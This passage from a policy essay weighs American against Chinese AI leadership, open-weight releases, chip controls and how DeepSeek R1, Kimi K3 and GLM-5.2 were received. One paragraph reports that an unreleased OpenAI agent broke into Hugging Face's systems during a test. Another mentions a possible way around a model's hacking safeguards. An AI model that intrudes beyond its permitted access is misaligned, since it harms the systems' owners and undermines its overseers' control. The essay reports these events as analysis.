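China's record thus shows how it behaves when a stronger country might stop it, which is weak evidence of how it would use a decisive advantage. America's record is more informative, because the United States has often been far stronger than its opponents, but that record isn't reassuring to the countries the United States attacked. Americans have good reason to set e above d, since American institutions still protect them far better than Chinese ones would. Many foreigners might reasonably do the opposite. It is therefore more plausible that the two governments are equally dangerous to the world as a whole than that they are equally dangerous to Americans, but this judgment depends on what China would do, which is very uncertain.

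### An open release and a secret project

How much any of this matters depends on the kind of Chinese lead. If DeepSeek, a private company, built the best model in the world and published its weights, the Chinese government would have no monopoly on it, so e could be very low for Americans. This scenario is the strongest argument that a Chinese lead would be no worse.

Beijing's control over Chinese models is a weak argument that a Chinese lead would be safer. Beijing can stop a model from leaving the country, and DeepSeek had to register before it gained permission for open release in October 2026. But once a model has been published, shutting it down at the company's headquarters would not affect the copies on other people's machines. If the model were hard to control, everyone who ran it would have to succeed in controlling it.

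Now suppose the Chinese state builds the same system in secret and keeps it. One chain of command could halt the work, no Chinese competitor would be close behind, and there would be no copies abroad. The argument from the party's fear of losing power is strongest in this case. But outsiders couldn't test the system, an engineer who spoke publicly about it would probably go to prison, and Xi or his successor would have sole use of it. A secret American project would also escape much of the scrutiny of courts and voters, but the president who controlled it would still have to leave office eventually, if the constitution held.

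Suppose, for illustration, that an American AI has a 0.7 probability of being safe and that d is 0.2, so an American victory is worth 0.56. If DeepSeek publishes its model and e is only 0.1, Americans should prefer a Chinese victory as long as the model's probability of being safe is above about 0.62. But if the Chinese state keeps the system secret and e is 0.6, Americans should prefer an American victory even if the Chinese system is certain to be safe.

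The argument from uncontrollable AI applies whether or not the weights are published, since a system that nobody can control is a disaster whether its developer is Chinese or American. The other two arguments depend on publication, and they conflict. Publishing the weights takes away the Chinese government's special power over the system, but also its ability to switch the system off. A Chinese lead therefore can't be one in which Beijing both has no special power over the technology and shuts it down in time.

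China's leading labs mostly release their models openly today, but a dangerous enough model might push Beijing towards secrecy. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Concern about American models such as Mythos had made the officials keener to protect China's own. A Chinese lab that overtook the Americans might therefore no longer be free to release its models.

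## A national lead or a diffuse AI economy

Many people who welcome Chinese open-weight models don't want China to lead in AI. They want nobody to be far ahead. Their ideal is a diffuse AI economy, in which many people, firms and countries share the power to build, run and profit from advanced AI. Other writers also praise "diffusion" but mean something else by it, and people often use an argument for one kind of diffusion as if it supported another. The word has three main meanings:

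- adoption, or the use of AI throughout a country's economy;
- export, or the sale of a country's chips, cloud services and models abroad, which is what David Sacks means by winning;
- the spread of control, so that many separate holders can run and change advanced AI without anyone's permission.

A country can have any one of these without the others. If every Belgian business rented AI from a single American company, Belgium would have adoption but no exports and no control. Japan was strong in exports in the 1980s. It excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, but Americans used computers more widely, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*. Brazil has a small example of control. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government published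 its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, in June 2026. Neither the American nor the Chinese government can switch it off, but owning it doesn't get Brazilian factories to use AI or make Brazil an exporter.

### Ding's case for adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best-known case for judging countries by adoption. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries gain power from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, by spreading them through the economy. He rejects the common view that a country becomes powerful by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits. General-purpose technologies keep improving, have uses in almost every industry, and need other inventions alongside them. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little until someone redesigned the factory around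 many small ones. Changes like that take decades, so getting the technology a few years early matters less than spreading it further, which a country does by training large numbers of ordinary engineers.

Ding compares the two theories in three historical cases. In the Industrial Revolution, Britain led both in the new industries and in the spread of machinery, so this case distinguishes the theories less clearly than the other two. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity by using machine tools in one industry after another, and its colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the last case, Japan led in several of the industries that were expected to decide its contest with the United States, but it never overtook the United States, which had more software engineers and computer scientists spread across its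 economy.

If AI takes 30 years to spread, a three-month lead is less than 1% of that time. But people who cite Ding to show that China is winning usually leave out his forecast. He concluded that the United States was better placed than China to develop the skills AI needs, because its specialists were more widely spread through the economy.

In testimony to the Senate's intelligence committee, Ding (2023) said that the theory concerns long-term economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. It therefore doesn't address the fear of a few months of superior Chinese cyberattacks.

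Three cases are also a small sample, and AI may differ from the earlier technologies. In Ding's theory, the supply of skilled people limits how fast a country adopts a technology. Electric motors couldn't help redesign factories, but AI agents can already do some of the work of fitting AI into a business. If agents take over most of that work, adoption could take years instead of decades, and a shortage of engineers would hold a country back less. Access to good models and enough chips would then matter more than Ding's history suggests.

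### Which country uses AI more

Confident claims about Chinese adoption of AI are common. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) points to AI in China's factories, ports, power grids and hospitals and suggests that China may already be years ahead. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to make use of AI and aren't aiming at AGI, but that doesn't show how well they have achieved their aims.

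CSIS considers it unclear whether China has any advantage in adoption, because the surveys contradict each other. In one of them, published by the software company SAS in July 2024, 83% of managers in China said their organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% in the United States. But 24% of the American organisations said they had fully implemented it, compared with 19% of the Chinese ones. These figures are more than two years old, and managers have a reason to exaggerate.

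Most of the newer figures measure whose models people use. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through business interfaces. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model the customer picks, Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Both figures can be right, because OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, while many large companies buy directly from a supplier. Neither figure measures how much work AI does in either economy.

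Adoption of open models could also contribute to a national lead. *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that free models let Chinese factories, logistics firms and robot makers use AI cheaply, which produces real-world data. If that data makes the next Chinese models better at physical work, China could gain most in the areas where it is already strong. The data would be much less useful for improving models that write software or prove theorems.

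### The danger of a few owners

A country can adopt AI everywhere while only a few companies control it. Those companies could charge high prices, refuse customers they disliked, or keep their best systems for themselves and sell the public weaker ones. An open model nearly as good as theirs limits all of this, even for customers who never use it.

Suppose a year's work by the best closed model is worth $100,000 to a law firm. An open model does work worth $70,000 and costs $10,000 to run, so the firm would net $60,000 by using it. The closed model's seller can then charge at most $40,000. At that price, the firm would lose nothing if the seller cut it off. Without the open model or any other competitor, the seller could charge nearly $100,000. The open model protects the firm less if it falls further behind the closed one. If its work were worth only $30,000, the seller could charge up to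 $80,000.

Competition among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already limits their prices, so a Chinese model helps an American law firm less than this example suggests. It helps more as a check on power that all three companies share, or that the American government has over all three. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the government soon followed its June order to Anthropic with restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Washington could in principle give every American lab the same order on the same day, but it couldn't recall a Chinese model that people had already downloaded.

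The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu made the argument against American labs most bluntly, on his personal blog on September 13, 2026. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates long passages of the post. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that determine how efficiently a chip does a model's arithmetic, and he expects AI to write them as well as he does within a year. He thinks society may move towards one of two extremes. One is communism, with much higher living standards for everyone. The other is a society like the one in *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city ruled by corporations. In that society, a tiny minority would have the best AI and everyone else would have only weak versions.

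Liu says he stays at DeepSeek because it gives its work away, which might make the second future a little less likely. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply. He compares Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, though she thinks Liu probably sees it as a fair answer to what Amodei has said about China. Readers in China mostly sided with Liu. The news sites Huxiu and 36Kr and the state-owned outlet Yicai covered the post sympathetically, and commenters on Chinese engineers' forums called Anthropic "techno-fascist". By September 18 DeepSeek had neither supported Liu nor asked him to take the post down. Zhang finds the reaction worrying because these engineers know the American AI community better than almost anyone else in China, and they are starting to conclude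 that hostility to China is its only motive.

His essay was popular partly because the idea was familiar. Editors at the Beijing Cultural Review had already contrasted America's runaway tech capital with DeepSeek's "human-centered" open approach. Readers of Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, voted overwhelmingly for him to translate the piece (*Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*).

Liu is persuasive about the danger of a few owners controlling AI, but much less so about DeepSeek as the remedy. He breaks off his description of the better future because he worries about the censors, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that the same government can stop DeepSeek from publishing. He also admits that he keeps working because other companies would build the same systems if he slowed down, an excuse American labs have long given.

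### Americans and Europeans who want open models

Some Western writers welcome open models for similar reasons. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Brooks (2025), a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, urged the United States to keep powerful models openly available "instead of pulling up the drawbridge". Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, worries more about governments than about prices. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, he imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand planning a protest overnight. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company has a record that a government might demand or a spy might steal. She can avoid creating that record by running a model on her own laptop.

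Gladstein regards China as a leading user of AI for surveillance and censorship, yet most of the best models a dissident could download are Chinese. He concedes that running AI locally is still at an early stage and that models small enough to run on a phone are too weak to power the assistants activists need.

Others want the same openness but would rather get it from Americans. Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority so that China doesn't end up supplying everyone. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules against open models would favour closed American companies at home and leave the open market to other countries. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. For customers who want lower prices and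 a supplier who can't cut them off, an equally good American open model would do just as well as a Chinese one.

Europeans more often want homegrown technology. The European Union stressed "digital sovereignty" after the order against Anthropic, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Sovereignty can mean control over the copy of a model one already has or independence from whoever makes the next one, so a European company can call its technology sovereign whether it builds on Chinese weights or refuses to.

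### Free models and costly dependence

A free Chinese model may still make its users dependent on China. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, compares Chinese open models to the telecoms equipment that China sold to poorer countries on cheap state credit. In 2006 Ethiopia accepted $1.5 billion from the Chinese company ZTE to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. The United States has also had trouble removing Chinese equipment from its rural networks. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion for the work, but the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion and it remains unfinished.

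Model weights are harder to use for this purpose, because the supplier can't take them back. Sharma agrees but looks at the chips, cloud services and licences around them. The "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 was DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, and the government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Alibaba gives Qwen away to attract customers to its cloud service. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. DeepSeek published a model in a number format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* also describes open weights as part of a national strategy to soften American chip bans, build up domestic chipmaking and spread Chinese technical standards.

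Users also want newer models. A ministry can keep its copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro forever, but the copy will look very old in two years, and only Moonshot can decide whether to publish a successor.

How serious this is depends on how hard it is to switch. Sharma says that moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, and that developers of Southeast Asia's leading regional models have deliberately used both American and Chinese base models. For now, a user who dislikes Beijing's terms can usually go elsewhere. That could change if a country's engineers, software and customised models all came to depend on one Chinese model family. Emily Weinstein of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission told Axios that poorer countries might end up with a "Huawei model on steroids". Closed American models create the same kind of dependence sooner, because their users don't have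 a copy of the model.

### Chips and attackers

Publishing weights doesn't give anyone the computers to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes at least ten of them. A university, a city or a medium-sized company can afford that. Gladstein's dissident can't, and if she rents the model from a hosting company, someone else can again see her questions. Open weights therefore spread control to many thousands of organisations, far more than three, but not to the general public.

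Because chips are scarce, the United States has more power over a diffuse AI economy than supporters of such an economy usually admit. American companies have most of the world's computing capacity, so a Chinese model may well run in an American data centre or on American chips. Training a model takes even more chips than running it. Amodei made this point in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, where he also denied wanting to ban open-weight models. He thinks bans would mainly protect American AI companies from competition, and he prefers chip controls, which limit how strong a Chinese model can be whether it is open or closed.

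In the same statement he called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, a claim made in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open weights. For example, he said, a model might quickly help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute. He proposed testing every sufficiently capable model before release, wherever it came from.

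The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* questions whether restricting one supplier controls a capability or only who can use it easily. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders about four months before GLM-5.3 came close. That much time is useful in software, where a company can fix a flaw and send out the repair in days, but it would be of little use against a new virus. Someone who wants AI to be widely held can therefore consistently favour delayed release for hacking skills and no release for models that make biological weapons much easier to develop. But one model can have both abilities, and nobody can withdraw it once it is released if the tests miss something.

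### Countries for which both leaders are foreign

Most governments would depend on foreign AI whether the United States or China led. The June order that led Anthropic to suspend its newest models worldwide showed how they could lose access. The Commerce Department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't sort users by nationality in real time. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American labs were born abroad, so a ban on foreigners would keep many engineers from using the models they build.

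Competitors responded within days. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders. Rio published its model a day later. The Japanese lab Sakana promoted Fugu Ultra as offering top performance without the risk of export controls. The government reversed the order, but foreign customers had learned that their access depended on Washington. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that much of the world would now be somewhat more likely to prefer Chinese open models.

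Other governments mostly avoid choosing between the United States and China. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen. Yet the Emirates' assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, Omran Sharaf, was in Washington that month for Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI and chip supplies. He told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". He also said it was in America's interest to have its technology deployed around the world, and that it was too early to tell how decisions like the one on Anthropic would affect that.

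Washington has responded to such countries by selling them American technology and discouraging homegrown alternatives. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, announced that 35 countries had signed a declaration on AI as part of Pax Silica, and dismissed digital sovereignty as "synchronized mediocrity". He has a point about cost, since only two countries build many leading models, but a country doesn't need the best model for most purposes. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an essay on a Biden-era rule that limited chip sales to most countries, suggested that those countries might jointly build a "mid-tier" system that would give them some autonomy without matching America's.

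China offered something closer to what they wanted. In Shanghai on July 17, Xi promised to promote open-source models and train thousands of AI practitioners across the developing world (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). Sharma writes that Malaysians have described Chinese open models as "something you can control".

Beijing then showed that it could also restrict access. AsiaOne reports that the draft export controls of October 16 would cover the deployment of restricted models on servers abroad but exempt websites, apps and programming interfaces. A foreign government that cares about sovereignty would prefer the reverse. Foreigners could freely use services that a Chinese company can monitor or shut off, while downloadable weights, which nobody can take back, would need approval. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account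 linked to state television drew the same distinction.

In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month by the Center for a New American Security, Vivek Chilukuri says the draft signals a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. Catherine Thorbecke, in her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), is a little less alarmed and thinks Beijing isn't closing off the supply now but is making clear that it can. She also thinks that closing it could hurt start-ups and research institutions abroad even more than the Chinese AI industry.

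A country that can use both American and Chinese models is safer than one that relies on only one supplier. If each supplier had a 10% chance of cutting it off in a given year, and the two decisions were unrelated, the country would lose both in only 1% of years. But the decisions probably are related, because a model that frightened Washington into restricting access might frighten Beijing too, as Mythos seems to have done. Third countries could then lose access to the best models from both suppliers when those models mattered most. Downloaded copies of older models would still work, which is a good reason to keep some.

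### When a lead and a diffuse economy conflict

Domestic adoption of AI is compatible with a national lead. Americans who want their country to stay ahead of China and those who want AI to be widely held can both support training more engineers, building power stations and helping small businesses use AI. They may disagree about whose models the businesses should use.

American labs could also release open models as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is somewhat better than Amazon's Ergo, without giving Chinese labs a general level of ability they lacked. Such a model might still be unusually good at something dangerous. The main cost would fall on American companies that sell closed models. In the law firm example, a better open model lowers the price these companies can charge, leaving them less income to help pay for the next frontier model.

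At the frontier, the conflict is unavoidable. If Anthropic published Claude Fable 5.2, anyone with enough chips could use America's best public model, and America would lose its lead in public models. If Anthropic keeps it closed, Anthropic and the American government decide who may use it. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) describes a choice between protecting an advantage by restricting access and spreading it so widely that the world comes to depend on it. But a company can also spread a closed model by selling it everywhere, which helps exports and leaves control with the company and the government.

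Chip controls also conflict with what Liu wants, though less obviously, because Amodei supports them but opposes a ban on open models. If the controls worked as he hopes, Chinese open models would fall further behind, and the closed companies would be freer to raise prices and refuse customers. Someone who supports the controls and also wants AI to be widely held needs an American or European lab to publish models that are nearly as good as the best. In December 2026 the best American open model was about six months behind the best models overall.

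A slowdown would also be easier if few companies had the best AI, because three American labs can agree on limits and inspectors can visit them. Nobody can inspect everyone who has downloaded a model, although most of those people couldn't train a better one.

If supporters of a national lead accepted a more diffuse economy, they would therefore give up some profits, the power to cut off foreign users, and perhaps the months when only American defenders have a new hacking model. Supporters of a diffuse economy who accepted an American lead would lose a fallback that no government can withdraw, and would have to rely on competition among a few companies, and on American courts and voters, to keep the leaders in check.

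## How Chinese open-weight releases have been received

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. It did about as well as o1, a similar model OpenAI had previewed the previous September. Over the next ten days, people broadly agreed that R1 was good but disagreed about who stood to lose from it. They called it a defeat for the United States, a catastrophe for Nvidia, a triumph for open research and a good reason to sell China fewer chips.

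### What people made of DeepSeek R1

In a comparison that stuck, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen likened DeepSeek's R1 model to Sputnik, the satellite with which the Soviet Union beat the United States into space in 1957 (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). Two days earlier, he had called the same model a gift to the world. These views are consistent, because R1 could be both a gift to anyone who downloaded it and a defeat for the United States as a power.

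Andreessen's comparison of R1 to Sputnik was more accurate about the American mood than about China's position, since it implied that R1 had put China ahead or soon would. R1 repeated what OpenAI had done a few months before, while Sputnik did something no American rocket had done, and the best Chinese models have stayed behind the best American ones on general tests ever since. The political responses were more alike. Sputnik pushed Congress to spend heavily on science and rockets, and R1 was probably one reason the US government began to promote American open models that July.

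Investors thought DeepSeek's success would hurt Nvidia. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% on January 27, erasing more than $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million to train V3, the model R1 was built on. Investors reasoned that if good models were that cheap, AI companies would need far fewer chips.

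This reading has held up worst. Nvidia's shares regained almost 9% the next day, according to MoneyWeek's *China's DeepSeek AI is a 'Sputnik moment' for the US*, and the four largest American technology companies went on to spend at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, by a count the Jamestown Foundation cites. The reading wrongly assumed that companies would keep building the same model for less money. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they put whatever they save into training a smarter one.

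He also thought V3's low cost was unsurprising. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by a factor of four each year, so matching a year-old American model should cost a quarter as much. He judged V3 somewhat worse than those models, enough to halve the expected cost again, to an eighth. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the figure was $40 million, an eighth of it is $5 million, close to what DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek therefore had no need to fake a low cost, which the entrepreneur Neal Khosla had accused it of doing when he called R1 a Chinese state "psyop". The reported figure does leave out the cost of DeepSeek's research and most of its chips.

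Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said DeepSeek's R1 showed that open models were overtaking proprietary ones, not that China was overtaking the United States. According to Capacity Media's *Meta's AI chief*, he pointed out that DeepSeek had built on PyTorch and Llama, both of which Meta gives away. On this reading, the losers were companies that keep their work secret, and Meta was among the winners.

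Yann LeCun's claim that open models were surpassing proprietary ones was wrong if taken literally. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well ahead of DeepSeek's model on many tests, and closed models were still ahead in December 2026. But open models have stayed close enough that a closed lab can't count on a long advantage, which is most of what its investors would worry about. LeCun's distinction between the success of open models and the success of China has become harder to apply, because nearly all the best open models are now Chinese.

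Amodei didn't think R1 had done the United States much harm. He expected AI better than nearly all people at nearly everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips. If China could get that many, the two countries would be level in AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more talent and industry to military uses. If it couldn't, America and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He argued that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips, and that DeepSeek's releases made those controls more important.

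Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that Chinese engineers were learning to do more with less because chips were scarce, so the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Amodei thought scarcity had little to do with that progress. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 fairly advanced Nvidia chips, and he guessed that the major American labs had only two or three times as many.

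China has since become short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result, according to the Jamestown Foundation. So Amodei was right that controls could keep China short of chips, but they haven't yet limited such models to America and its allies, as he hoped. He estimated that V3 matched American models seven to ten months older. In December 2026, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind, though by a different measure. Anthropic blames distillation and leaks in the controls. The Brookings explanation also fits these facts, and we can't know what would have happened in those two years without the controls.

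R1 may have mattered most to other Chinese companies. Zhipu, now Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, one of its product directors, said R1 changed his bosses' minds because it showed a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money by selling access. He added that Americans wouldn't buy access to a closed Chinese model anyway.

### Kimi K2, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

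Moonshot released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025 and a reasoning version, K2 Thinking, that November. Moonshot said K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 at some tasks, such as searching the web for hard-to-find facts. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the site where most open models appear, welcomed another open model that had passed a closed one, and wondered whether to expect a DeepSeek moment every couple of months. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, had been less positive about the first K2. He was comparing Chinese open models with American ones, and wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that one DeepSeek moment should have been enough to wake America up.

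DeepSeek's V4 models followed in the spring of 2026. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, so the model was a threat mainly because of its price. In a discussion published by Brookings, Kyle Chan said that Chinese models offer about 90% of an American model's abilities at a fraction of the cost, which endangers the business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, sounded much gloomier when he spoke to investors that May. An American who heard only Chan would not have known that Liang thought he was losing, though Liang had a reason to stress his shortage of chips, since he could use investors' money to buy more.

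Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, days after a US government order led Anthropic to suspend its newest models. Shen (2026) reports that it was the first Chinese language model to rank among the world's top three on leading benchmarks, and that users praised it as China's first open model reliable enough for everyday programming. The model did less well on CAISI's unpublished programming test.

Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California, San Diego, told Shen that as Chinese models approached the hacking and biological abilities of Mythos, Beijing might decide they were too dangerous to publish. An engineer at Zhipu told the Jamestown Foundation that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models changes little. He argued that most people lack the computers to do serious harm with such a model, and that the United States, the only country with enough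 of them, already has better models. His argument addresses threats to China's national security, but it applies less well to attacks on hospitals, because a criminal gang can rent enough computing power to carry one out.

The first well-known use of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in a security emergency was defensive. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) reports that in July an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response. This is hard to count as an American defeat, since a company based in New York used a Chinese model to defend itself against an American one.

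### Kimi K3

Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27. In blind tests run by the firm Arena, developers preferred K3's web-page coding to that of every leading American model, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and K3 tied with Sol in the general text ranking. Moonshot ranked K3 below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 overall. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that K3 was less of a bargain than earlier Chinese models, because it cost roughly $12 per million tokens, about what Anthropic charges for its mid-range models. Chris McGuire, the critic of chip sales to China, told Froman that K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open one.

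TNW's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”* collects four verdicts from the days after the launch:

| Speaker | Who had lost | What he concluded |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, adviser to Trump | The United States | America should regulate AI less and stop blocking data centres |
| Vinod Khosla, investor | The United States | Sacks was right, and immigration policy was also driving talent away |
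| Gary Marcus, critic of the AI industry | By implication, those paying for America's data centres | Congress should investigate |
| Gavin Baker, investor | OpenAI and Anthropic | Cheaper models help chipmakers, power companies, cloud companies and software makers |

Marcus based his demand on a Goldman Sachs chart in which American cloud companies' investment reaches about $1 trillion in 2027, eight times China's. He asked what the money was for if Moonshot could nearly match American models with so much less investment. Part of the answer is that American companies also need chips to serve their customers. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days because it had run out of computing capacity.

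Sacks wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" and blamed, among other things, the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. But approval was only a proposal, so it can't explain how Moonshot caught up. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Anthropic had suggested its version just five weeks earlier. Sacks's argument makes more sense as a warning about what such rules would do later. He has also argued against AI regulation for years, even when he had no Chinese model to cite.

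By the weekend Sacks was also blaming the guardrails on American models, which he called "woke" and "lobotomized". *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?* (Nusca, 2026) describes the quarrel that followed. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, called Dean Ball of OpenAI a "supreme idiot" for disputing Sacks's criticisms. Sriram Krishnan, by then a former White House adviser, praised the investor Bill Gurley's view that the government should let the free market work. People who had helped write the same AI policy now disagreed about whether K3 was an emergency.

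Ball, who had advised the Trump White House before he joined OpenAI, thought open models could leave everyone worse off. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes him as writing that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism". Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that people should use excellent open models wherever they come from. Each man's view suited his employer, since OpenAI sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs either kind.

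The stock market reacted less sharply to the launch of Kimi K3 than it had to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. The Nasdaq fell 1.4% the day after the launch, in a sell-off that had already begun, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. It had fallen 3.1% on the Monday of the R1 panic. Analysts quoted in Liu's *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026) expected demand for computing to keep rising, which suggests that investors had learned from R1.

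Quartz (2026) reports that shares in Moonshot's Chinese competitors dropped sharply. Those shareholders lost money because of a Chinese advance, while the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was cutting its costs by switching to Chinese models, according to Fortune (2026). A count of wins by country would misclassify both the shareholders' losses and Coinbase's savings.

The administration had to choose between these groups when it considered a ban. Some officials had previously sought de facto bans on foreign open models, and K3 revived their efforts. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) warned that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. A ban would also do little to limit K3's use abroad, since foreign companies could keep using it while American companies paid more for alternatives.

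Bessent debated sanctions and trade bans for weeks with Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. They backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The White House instead accused Moonshot of building K3 by covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable. At the same time, Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios praised ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports. This distinction allowed officials to threaten a Chinese company without threatening the American companies that used its model.

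### American open models

The administration had been promoting American open models for a year by then. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that start-ups could build on an open model without depending on its developer, that businesses and agencies could keep sensitive data on their own machines, and that academics needed open models for research. It also said that open models might become the world's standard in some fields, which gave them "geostrategic value", so America needed leading ones founded on American values. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models.

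OpenAI had started to move toward open models before the plan came out. Soon after R1's release, Sam Altman wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He postponed its open model in July 2025 for more safety tests. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version that August but kept the stronger GPT-5 closed. Altman described the open models as part of an open AI stack made in the United States and based on democratic values.

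Amazon's Ergo, from December 1, 2026, is the strongest attempt so far at an American alternative to Chinese models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Amazon pitched it as one. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests. Amazon rents out the computers on which companies run open models, so it can make money from a model it gives away, whereas Anthropic has no such business.

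Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute think scattered releases like these won't win developers back. Companies that build products on a model want to know when the next version will arrive, and American labs publish open models irregularly. Leading labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can work together against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose that Congress grant this protection to labs that promise in return to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have checked each one for danger.

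The proposal gives the labs something they want in return for something they would rather not do. Much depends on how soon after launch they publish their models. Ergo was about six months behind the best closed model in December, so a lab that waited a year would be offering something worse than Ergo. To compete with Moonshot, it would have to publish its models after about three months, while customers were still paying a lot for them.

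Hedlin would instead have the government set standards for performance and safety and promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models met them. He also suggests that closed labs sell open labs the right to train on the outputs of closed models, which would make distillation a licensed business. One of his arguments is that if America had no advanced open models of its own, China could see any American proposal to limit such models as a pretext for hobbling Chinese industry.

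### From a safety worry to a patriotic aim

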